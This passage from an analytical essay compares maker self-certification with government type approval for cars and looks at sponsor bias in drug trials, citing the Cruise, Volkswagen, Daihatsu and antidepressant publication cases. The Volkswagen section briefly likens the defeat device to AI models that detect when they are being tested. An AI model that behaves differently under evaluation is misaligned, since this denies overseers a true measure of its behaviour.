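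The figures also come from budget requests, in which NHTSA has an interest in looking effective. The 2025 request credits enforcement of the standards with preventing tens of thousands of deaths a year. That may be a fair estimate of what safer cars achieve, but it is hard to see how anyone could separate the effect of the testing programme from the effect of the standards, or from what makers would have done anyway.

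Compliance testing is a small part of how unsafe cars are found. In 2024 NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls of all kinds, covering more than 35 million vehicles and items. Even if all of the 3.5 million had been recalled in that year, they would have made up only a tenth of the total. The rest of the system responds to problems on the road, through about 80,000 consumer complaints a year, reports that makers must file, and defect investigations, of which NHTSA opened 98 across 2023 and 2024.

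The money and staff behind the checks have shrunk.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety compliance | $14.8 million | $12.5 million | $8.5 million (request) | No separate figure |
| All enforcement | $22.3 million | $19.3 million | $15.7 million | No separate figure |
| Staff paid from the vehicle safety account | 435 | 484 | 390 | 368 |
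| Staff of the whole agency | 762 | 782 | 590 | 544 |

The compliance budget also covers work on imports and fuel economy, so only part of it goes to testing. For fiscal 2024 the agency had asked for $36.4 million for all enforcement, including more staff for automated driving. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* attributes some of the later fall in staff to a transfer of support functions to the Department of Transportation. The transfer explains the planned drop from 390 to 368 staff in the vehicle safety account, but probably little of the much larger drop the year before, because the agency did not expect resources to move in earnest until late in fiscal 2026.

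Auditors had found weaknesses before these cuts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1986) that NHTSA's compliance testing had left out 13 of the 39 standards it could test. NHTSA promised to cover all of them over about five years and added four the next year. A maker that knew which standards NHTSA was not testing could have certified its vehicles to those standards with little fear of a test.

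The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed the programme again in 2021. Its report, *Weaknesses in NHTSA’s Training and Guidance Limit Its Ability*, found that NHTSA had no documented procedure or training for reviewing test reports from its contract laboratories. This may be the most worrying finding, since an independent test protects nobody if the reviewer misses a failure in the report. The auditors also found that NHTSA had missed its 120-day deadline on 87.5% of petitions to create or change standards between March 2016 and December 2020. NHTSA agreed to all six of the OIG's recommendations.

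A second audit, the Department of Transportation OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), examined a sample of defect investigations from 2018 to 2021. According to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*, the auditors found that NHTSA routinely failed to finish investigations on time and did not document information consistently. Slow investigations are a particular problem because people are already driving the cars.

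None of this proves that American cars often break the standards. Makers have strong reasons to comply, including lawsuits and the cost of a recall. But it is hard to tell from the public record whether makers are complying or the agency is just seldom checking.

### Where the standards stop

The standards developed around hardware such as brakes, seat belts, glass and fuel tanks, though some also cover software. The stability standard tests a computer's control of the brakes, and a 2024 rule requires automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA expects to save at least 360 lives a year. Each of these tests one narrow function in a situation that engineers can repeat exactly, and no standard measures whether a computer can drive a car safely across a city.

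A maker can therefore take an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, add software that does the driving, and certify the car under the same standards as before. The label is true, but it covers parts such as the seat belts and brakes, not the driving software. NHTSA acknowledges this gap in its 2025 budget request, which describes new technologies that "may not be fully tested before release" and that fall outside any applicable standard. Wireless updates can also change the software after the car leaves the factory, while the certificate concerns the standards in force when the maker built the car.

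If the software drives badly, NHTSA can still treat it as a safety defect and seek a recall, even if the car violates no standard. The agency must show an unreasonable risk, usually with evidence gathered after the cars are on the road. States can add their own requirements, as California does by requiring a permit to test or deploy driverless cars.

Cars without human controls conflict more directly with the old rules. Their makers can certify where the 2020 notice allows it, or apply for an exemption. The general exemption normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year per maker. Nuro, which built small delivery robots, received one in 2020. NHTSA can also use a separate power to exempt vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstration. According to the law firm Foley, in 2025 the agency opened this second exemption to vehicles built in the United States, as part of a new framework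 for automated vehicles. Until then, only imported vehicles could use it.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an investigation into the basis for that certification. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, but Zoox had to remove its statements that the vehicles met all federal safety standards. The case suggests that NHTSA can question the certification of a novel vehicle after the fact, though the process took years and ended in a negotiated exemption instead of a ruling on the evidence.

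NHTSA's other main source of information is its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency publishes these reports, which are useful because a company must file them even when they reflect badly on it, and can face penalties for filing a false one. But the order does not require companies to report miles driven, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025 to reduce the burden on companies, which now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

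Federal policy in 2026 was moving mainly towards making automated vehicles easier to deploy. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, NHTSA planned to rewrite standards that assume a human driver, speed up exemptions and further simplify crash reports. The details of its vehicle safety programmes depended on a transport funding law that Congress had not yet passed at the time of the request.

The certification law does not require a safety case. The closest it comes is letting NHTSA ask a maker for the basis of its certificate, which covers compliance with existing standards, not how well the vehicle drives itself. In February 2026, House lawmakers took up a draft SELF DRIVE Act that would have required companies to prepare a safety case for automated vehicles, while letting them sell many more vehicles under exemptions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had proposed a similar requirement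 for its permits in 2025. Such a requirement would fill a gap, but its value would depend on whether officials could assess the safety case critically and reject it, because a safety case that nobody reviews has the same weakness as a certificate.

### Cruise

The crash-reporting order had its hardest test after a crash in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

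Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that the department had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video in several meetings but that poor internet connections had interfered. The employees did not mention the dragging and hoped officials would see it in the video.

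Cruise's written report to NHTSA was worse, because it described the impact but left out the dragging. The company reported selectively within a single event, describing the part that another driver had caused and omitting the part that its own software had caused. An official who checked every statement in the report against the video up to the first stop would have found nothing wrong.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Cruise later settled with the state's utilities commission for $112,500. In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi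 business the next month.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Fines of that size would hardly deter a company that thought leaving something out of a report might save its permits. Losing the permits did the company far more harm, and California suspended them within three weeks, while the federal penalty took almost a year. The case therefore supports permits that an authority can withdraw more strongly than it supports reporting duties alone. Federal regulators have since loosened one rule by giving companies more time to file reports, although a few extra days may also make the reports more accurate.

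### Waymo's and Tesla's numbers

The federal government has no driving test for automated cars, so the public has to judge them largely by statistics that the companies publish. Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company) and Tesla both publish figures that make their technology look much safer than human drivers, but outsiders can check far more of Waymo's figures than Tesla's.

In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo also lets readers download its crash data and mileage, and they can match the crashes to the reports it files under NHTSA's order.

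Waymo still produced this evidence itself. It counted the miles, and its employees chose the methods. The human benchmark needs an adjustment for minor crashes that drivers don't report to the police, and a larger adjustment makes Waymo look better. Journal reviewers can criticise the size of the adjustment, but they cannot inspect the cars' logs. The result for serious injuries is more convincing because people seldom leave such crashes unreported, so the adjustment matters less. The data were too thin to draw conclusions about deaths, since American drivers have roughly 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

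Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver assistance in the third quarter of 2025, against one for every 702,000 miles or so for the average American driver, a roughly ninefold difference. Tesla's figure measures the driver and the system together, because a human has to supervise Autopilot and can take over. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while the national average includes much older cars on every kind of road.

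A system can appear safer than human drivers just because of the roads it uses. Suppose that human drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and that they do 30% of their miles on motorways. They then average one crash every 645,000 miles. A system that is exactly as safe as a human on each type of road, but does 90% of its miles on motorways, averages one crash every 1.54 million miles, which makes it appear 2.4 times as safe.

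In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for motorways and other roads for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which removes part of the problem. Tesla did not release the individual crash records or the mileage records that an outsider would need to redo the calculation.

| What an outsider could check in 2025 | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who was driving | The software | The software, with a human supervising |
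| Data behind the headline figures | Crashes and mileage available for download | Averages only |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same cities | Mainly national averages and other Teslas |
| Peer review | Yes, of a paper by Waymo employees | None of the published averages |
| Descriptions of crashes in NHTSA's public data | Mostly readable | Withheld as confidential business information |

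Waymo's figures therefore deserve considerably more weight, but neither company's figures could replace tests of specific behaviours. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo recalled its software in December. Nobody had been hurt, so the violations did not appear in the crash statistics.

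## Does government type approval work better than self-certification?

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a representative example of a new car model before the maker can sell it. This process, called type approval, provides in some ways much better evidence than the maker's own certification. But the maker still supplies the test cars and most of the documents, and two of the worst certification scandals in the industry's history involved cars that governments had approved.

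### How a model gets approved

Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN Regulation, such as one on brakes, accept each other's approvals under it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) extends this mutual recognition to whole cars. A car model must meet more than 70 safety, environmental and technical requirements, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024).

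The maker applies to one approval authority, in whichever member state it chooses, and submits a folder of drawings, data and descriptions. It also declares that no other authority has refused the model or withdrawn its approval, and that it has not withdrawn an application elsewhere. Without that declaration, a maker could try one country after another until an authority approved the model, much like a company that runs five crash tests and reports only the best. The maker can still start with the authority it expects to be the most lenient.

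A technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body that the authority has designated, then tests the car model or watches the maker test it. Where the rules allow a range of test conditions, the technical service may pick any value in the range, so a maker gains less by tuning a car to a single setting. The maker can ask to replace some physical tests with computer simulations.

If the model passes, the authority issues a certificate that is valid throughout the EU. The authority must also verify that the maker can keep building cars that match the approved example, a requirement called conformity of production. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds. Type approval therefore includes a form of self-certification, since the government doesn't inspect most of the cars.

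### What the maker still supplies

In comments to the Australian government, the American Automotive Policy Council (2025), which represents Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, wrote that most national authorities in the EU have no laboratory capable of many of the tests. According to the council, makers choose a testing company from an official list, hire it, and send it a dozen or more pre-production cars built for testing. The council wants Australia to accept American certificates, so it has a reason to stress these weaknesses, but under the EU regulation, makers do provide the vehicles. For certain subjects, the EU also lets a maker's own accredited laboratory act as the technical service that runs the tests.

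American cars are subject to both kinds of system, because the emissions rules, unlike the safety standards, require a government certificate.

| | US safety standards | US emissions rules | EU type approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before sale | Nobody | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One national authority |
| Who runs the tests before sale | The maker | The maker; the EPA repeats some | A technical service, or in some cases the maker |
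| Who supplies the cars for those tests | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| Who supplies the cars for later checks | Dealers | Mostly owners | Sellers, owners or the maker |

Control over the sample can matter more than who runs the test. In the earlier car seat example, an honest pass raised the probability of safety from 0.80 to 0.95. Suppose the company can prepare the seat it sends in, and this raises an unsafe design's chance of passing from 20% to 80%. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 4.75 to about 1.19, and the probability of safety rises only to 0.83. This can happen even when the laboratory is independent and its result is accurate, because the seat it tested differs from the ones sold.

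### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions. According to the EPA, it did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, which seldom happens on a road. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. The rest of the time, it let the car emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at 10 to 40 times the legal level.

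The EPA had certified these cars, and European authorities had approved their counterparts. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the cheating, because the cars did pass it. AI developers have a related problem with models that detect when someone is testing them.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wasn't looking for fraud when it commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. It expected diesel cars to be cleaner in America than in Europe because the American limits were stricter. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in a California government laboratory.

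Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software change, but California's regulators tested them again and found little improvement. The EPA and California then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 American cars with the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and buy back cars.

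The American Automotive Policy Council cites the Volkswagen case as proof that the American system catches what type approval misses. American regulators deserve credit for pressing Volkswagen when European ones had not. But their strongest means of pressure was the EPA's power to refuse to certify the next year's cars for emissions, and NHTSA has no such power over safety. The case is a good argument for testing under conditions the maker did not expect, and a fairly good one for requiring a regulator's approval before sale.

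### Daihatsu

In a cruder case, Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests, after a tip from a whistleblower. The cars had altered door linings, and CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* put their number at 88,000, built in Thailand and Malaysia. Daihatsu found a second problem with a side-collision test in May and commissioned an outside committee to investigate.

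The committee reported in December. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) records 174 further irregularities in 25 test categories, affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest dated from 1989, and Fortune (2023) reported that they became more common from 2014. Some airbag tests used a different control unit from the one in the cars on sale. Staff also filed false reports on headrest impacts and test speeds, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

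For more than thirty years, the approval system accepted false evidence that it was supposed to check. An authority that relies on a maker's test records can check that the numbers are within the limits, but not that the test was run as described. The committee's chair blamed conditions in which staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and could not report problems to their superiors. Toyota acknowledged that it had been taking more models from other companies since 2013 and that this may have burdened Daihatsu. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

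Daihatsu retested the cars and found that most met the standards, and TÜV Rheinland Japan, a technical service, confirmed the results. The exception in Toyota's notice concerned whether the doors of two related models would unlock after a side collision. Daihatsu's engineering protected buyers, but the certification did not, because a safe car and an unsafe car would have had the same false report. The report therefore had a likelihood ratio of one, meaning it gave no evidence of whether a car was safe.

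Daihatsu stopped shipping every model it had developed. In January 2024 the transport ministry revoked the certifications of three models (Insurance Journal, 2024) and told other manufacturers to search their own records. That June, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported irregularities in 38 current and past models. In one rear-collision test, Toyota had used an 1,800-kilogram trolley instead of the required 1,100-kilogram one. Toyota could reasonably say that this made the test harsher, but a regulator can't know what a pass means if companies decide for themselves which departures from the procedure are harmless.

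### Europe's reform

The EU responded to the Volkswagen scandal with Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020. According to the VDA, the German carmakers' association, the old procedure mainly tested prototypes before approval. The new one adds regular checks on cars already on the market.

Each EU member state must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there, with a minimum of five. With about 12 million registrations across the EU, that comes to about 300 tests. NHTSA bought 46 vehicles for compliance testing in 2021, according to the American Automotive Policy Council, or about one for every 330,000 sold. The comparison is rough because one car can undergo several tests and much of Europe's testing concerns emissions, but European law still requires considerably more testing than NHTSA carries out.

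The reform also made approval harder to game. It prohibits designs that perform well in tests but break the rules in normal driving. Authorities and technical services can demand access to a car's software, and manufacturers must give qualified outside testers the settings they need to reproduce the approval test. According to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* (2020), technical services must pass independent audits to get and keep their designation.

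The European Commission, the EU's executive, can now test cars itself. If it hires a technical service, it may not use the one that did the original approval test. It must publish the results with the maker's name. According to EUbusiness, the Commission doesn't have to run a minimum number of tests and selects cases by risk and suspicion. The Commission must also assess each active approval authority once every five years, normally in a visit of no more than two days.

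The Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. For the 200,000 cars with weak seat anchors in the earlier example, the maximum would be €6 billion. If the maker expected to pay all of it, cheating to save $10 million would not be worthwhile if the chance of discovery were above about 0.2%, treating euros and dollars as equal. However, few makers would expect to pay the maximum, and the fine deters cheating only if someone tests the cars.

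### What the checks have found

The European Court of Auditors examined the new system in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, looking mainly at carbon dioxide figures. Makers must test at least one car in every 5,000 they produce in each vehicle family, and the authority must attend at least one test per maker every three years. In 2020 and 2021, the German authority witnessed tests on 79 cars, the Italian authority witnessed tests on two, and the Dutch authority witnessed none, although the Commission had allowed authorities not to attend during the pandemic. The law also requires countries to test cars already on the road for air pollution, and all three tested fewer than required. Italy tested none in those two years because it could not find a contractor.

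By the middle of 2023, the Commission had not assessed any approval authorities and had no plans to. This is a serious gap in a system where approval from the most lenient authority gives access to the whole market. The auditors did not find that any authority was too lenient, but nobody had done the work needed to find out.

None of the 81 witnessed tests showed a problem. That would suggest a failure rate below about 4%, but makers ran these tests with an official in the room. Results can look very different when officials choose the products themselves. The European Commission's *EU testing of child car seats reveals multiple failures* (2026) describes a campaign where authorities from eight countries selected nine models of child seat at random. Seven failed at least one crash test in the UN Regulation that child seats must meet. Headrests broke, and some seats did not adequately protect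 the dummy's head, neck or chest. The authorities classed six products as a serious risk, and two had been recalled before the announcement.

Nine seats are a very small sample, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Even a 40% failure rate would be alarming for a product that needs approval before sale. The announcement does not explain whether the makers had submitted better seats for approval, let production quality slip afterwards, or sold seats without a valid approval. In Britain, *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*, the government's account of its 2024 checks, reports that all four replacement exhaust parts tested on one Vauxhall model failed.

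New cars have done much better on pollution. *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found no failures in its standard laboratory and road tests in 2023, though one car failed on durability. Some cars emitted a lot under heavy load or at high altitude, where the software reduces the pollution controls to protect the engine. National authorities had checked and approved these strategies in principle. More testing helps little in such cases, because the regulator has already accepted the maker's explanation.

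The reform has also done little about cars approved before it. The ICCT, which had commissioned the Volkswagen measurements, warned in its *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) that many older diesels still emitted high levels of nitrogen oxides on the road. It reminded the authorities that the EU's highest court allows software that weakens pollution controls only to avoid immediate risks of damage or accident.

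Carmakers had also been gaming the carbon dioxide test for years without illegal software. Between 2009 and 2019, new cars' average emissions fell by 16% in the laboratory but by less than 7% on the road. The auditors attributed the gap mainly to loopholes in the test, which a more realistic procedure largely closed from 2017. A type-approval authority that faithfully applied the old procedure would have approved all those cars.

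### The case for each system

American makers argue that self-certification makes them fully responsible for their cars. A maker without official approval has to build in a margin of safety, knowing that NHTSA may buy any model from any dealer to test. The American Automotive Policy Council calls self-certification "trust-but-verify" and type approval "verify-but-trust". It adds that American regulators collect far more data on crashes and complaints, and that they were first to identify nearly all the major global recalls, including the one for Takata's exploding airbags.

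The argument about random purchases is strong, and the child seat example supports it. The argument about responsibility is weaker, because EU law also holds the maker responsible for every aspect of approval and production. The council goes too far when it writes that manipulation like Daihatsu's "would not be possible" in the United States. NHTSA tests a few dozen cars a year, so a false test record for any particular part would probably go undetected. America's better crash data does not depend on who certifies the car, since a country could require approval before sale and collect the same data afterwards.

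Defenders of type approval answer that it is better to catch a defect before anyone is driving the car. If a maker sells 200,000 cars with a bad part and a third of the owners ignore the recall, about 67,000 of those cars stay on the road. An approval authority can block the model before any are sold. It must also refuse a model that meets every requirement but still presents a serious risk, whereas NHTSA can act only once the car is on sale. This is a real advantage for new technology, where written standards are most likely to have gaps.

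Approval before sale is probably better than self-certification at catching honest mistakes, such as a misread rule or an overlooked weak part. It does much less to stop a maker that is willing to deceive, since that maker can specially prepare the sample or falsify the record. Catching deception depends less on which system is used than on whether someone independent regularly buys the product and tests it in ways the maker cannot predict.

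### Does either system save more lives?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the certification system on safety. A 2016 analysis for the European Commission, cited by the American Automotive Policy Council, found that American and European cars were broadly equivalent in front and side crashes and that most cars exceeded the legal minimum by a wide margin. This is mild evidence against a large difference between the systems, but the two markets also differ in their standards, crash-test ratings and buyers' tastes. If most cars far exceed the minimum, the method of certifying it may matter mainly for the worst ones.

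National death rates are even less useful for comparing the two systems. Around 2023, road crashes killed about 120 people per million in the United States, which uses self-certification, and about 46 per million in the EU, which uses type approval. But Americans drive much more, in larger vehicles and often on faster roads, and they wear seat belts less than people in many European countries. Canada and South Korea also use self-certification, and their rates were close to 50 per million. Canadian cars are certified to standards very similar to the American ones, so the certification system can hardly explain why the American rate is more than twice Canada's.

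South Korea switched from type approval to self-certification for vehicles in 2003, which is about the closest thing to a natural experiment available. Road deaths there had already been falling for years because of other changes, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be biased in favor of self-certification. A better study would buy the same kinds of product at random from a market under each system, run the same tests on them and compare failure rates.

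### Approving a driver

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for self-driving cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, a UN Regulation, is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's certificates. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and leaves each country to write the rules into its own law and certify cars in its own way.

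Under the new rules, the software must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase Connected Automated Driving reports from the draft. The maker must test the software in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The maker must then set out a safety case and keep reporting on the cars once they are in use, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design onwards, and this system must be audited (UN News, 2026).

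Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is sensible because no list of tests could cover everything that happens in a city, but it gives the maker more room to interpret its own results. Two competent officials could disagree about whether a car drives carefully, but not about whether a head-injury score is above 1,000. An audit can establish that a company has a good procedure for finding hazards without revealing that its cars drive past stopped school buses.

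The choice of approval authority will therefore matter more than it does for brakes. The maker again decides where to apply, and if one country accepts a thin safety case, others that apply the UN Regulation may have to accept the approval. The duty to report what happens on the road is probably the best protection, since it can expose a mistaken approval within months.

The rules had little practical effect in 2026. After the forum adopts a UN Regulation, countries have six months from formal notification to object, so the first approvals could come around the start of 2027 at the earliest. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, notes that the draft took about ten years to finalise. The United States would need its own rulemaking to make the global version binding there. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*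 (2026), by the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

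## What happens when drug makers run their own trials?

The sponsor of a drug trial designs it, pays doctors to treat the patients and analyses the results, usually with help from a hired research firm. But universities and governments run trials too, often on the same drugs, so researchers can compare a company's results with those from people with less to gain. They can also compare what a company told the regulator with what it told everyone else.

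### How often sponsors get the result they want

The usual starting point is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It pooled comparisons from 75 papers, each of which had grouped a set of drug or device studies by who paid for them. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that something happened 1.27 times as often in the industry's studies as in the others.

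| Industry studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

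If 50 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, the first ratio implies that about 64 of every 100 company trials do. Something other than luck must then explain roughly a fifth of the companies' favourable results. The figures on harms are too uncertain to support any conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Reviewers of medical trials use a standard checklist for risk of bias, which covers things like whether patients were assigned to the drug at random and whether many dropped out. Company trials did about as well as others on most of the list, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry studies have a bias the checklist cannot explain. The checklist mostly covers how well a company carried out its trial, and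 is little help in judging whether the company picked a fair question. A reviewer who has only the published paper will also struggle to notice an outcome that the company left out.

The previous version of the review, which *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* summarises, covered 48 papers and gave a ratio of 1.24 for favourable results. Later evidence is consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those it funded jointly with others. Both figures are probably higher than for industry-funded trials in general, since people tend to cite successes.

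### Do companies just back better drugs?

Defenders of industry research reasonably reply that companies drop weak drugs early and will not spend $50 million on a drug that is unlikely to work, while public funders often take on harder questions. Company trials would then succeed more often even if everyone ran their trials fairly.

This must be part of the explanation, but not all of it. Better drugs would produce better results. They would not make a paper's conclusions more favourable than its own results, as the last row of the table suggests happened. Companies are also not very good at choosing drugs that will do well in trials. In about half of the sponsors' antidepressant trials discussed below, drugs that the FDA later approved did not clearly beat a placebo.

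Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are a better test of whether sponsorship affects results. Heres and colleagues (2006) collected such trials of newer antipsychotics in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Of the 42 reports they found, 33 had a company sponsor, and 90% of these favoured the sponsor's drug overall. Different companies' trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions. Olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone for the same patients, so the quality of the drugs does not explain the pattern.

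Heres and colleagues pointed to the choice of doses and patients, among other things, as sources of bias. A sponsor can give the rival drug at a dose too low to work well, or so high that it causes side effects. In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, doctors also gave some patients an older drug, imipramine, at an average of 206 milligrams a day. The average was 140 in six earlier trials that the same company had run in adults. Nearly a third of the adolescents on imipramine left the trial because of side effects, which made paroxetine look easier to tolerate. Checking the figures would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the trial's design.

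Industry funding does not always inflate estimates of a drug's benefit. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies reported larger benefits when industry had not sponsored them. A plausible reason is that a company needs to know whether its drug works before paying for human trials, while an academic needs a publishable result. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 other studies.

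### The same trials in two sets of files

The FDA's files allow a cleaner test because researchers can use them to hold the drug and the trial constant. Companies must tell the agency in advance about trials they intend to use for approval, as *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* explains, so the files include trials that failed.

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and four colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from FDA files and looked for each one in the journals. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, and companies had published all but one of these, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look successful, and only three were published as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded,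 but the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four newer drugs. They measured each drug's effect as the difference in average improvement between drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary between patients). By convention, an effect of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

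| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1987–2002 | 2008–2013 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Unsuccessful trials that companies reported as unsuccessful | 11% | 47% |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11% comes from the follow-up's count, which differs slightly from the 2008 count. The journals exaggerated the effect by about a third for the older drugs and a fifth for the newer ones. When Turner and colleagues looked only at doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared. But the agency approves the doses that did well in trials, so this comparison leaves out much of what companies had reason to hide.

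Two drugs accounted for nearly all of the remaining problem. Vilazodone's sponsors ran seven trials. Five failed, and journals published only the two that succeeded. One failed trial of desvenlafaxine was never published. The company combined two others in a single paper and highlighted an analysis that treated dropouts differently from the planned one. The combined result was statistically significant under that analysis, but not when Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the planned analysis.

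The FDA knew about vilazodone's failed trials and approved it anyway, because it traditionally asked for two successful trials, however many failed. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing each trial has a 1.2% chance of passing at least two out of seven, which is 19 times its chance of passing two out of two. Because 1.2% is still low, two successes out of seven are fairly good evidence that the drug does something. However, the regulator could work this out only because it knew there had been seven trials.

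Doctors also could not have corrected the published results with a standard discount, because reporting bias varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that, among the older drugs, companies had published every trial of fluoxetine but left 67% of bupropion trials unpublished. The effect in the FDA's files was 10% below the published one for fluoxetine and 41% below it for nefazodone. Cutting every published effect by a third would therefore have understated fluoxetine's effect and overstated nefazodone's.

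### Study 329

A trial that the company publishes can also mislead. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329 at 12 centres in the United States and Canada from 1994. For eight weeks, 93 adolescents with major depression took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), 95 took imipramine and 87 took a placebo.

The protocol, the written plan for the trial, named two primary outcomes that would determine whether the trial succeeded. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score halved or fell to 8 or below. The protocol also defined a 4-point difference on the scale as large enough to matter to patients, and listed six secondary outcomes.

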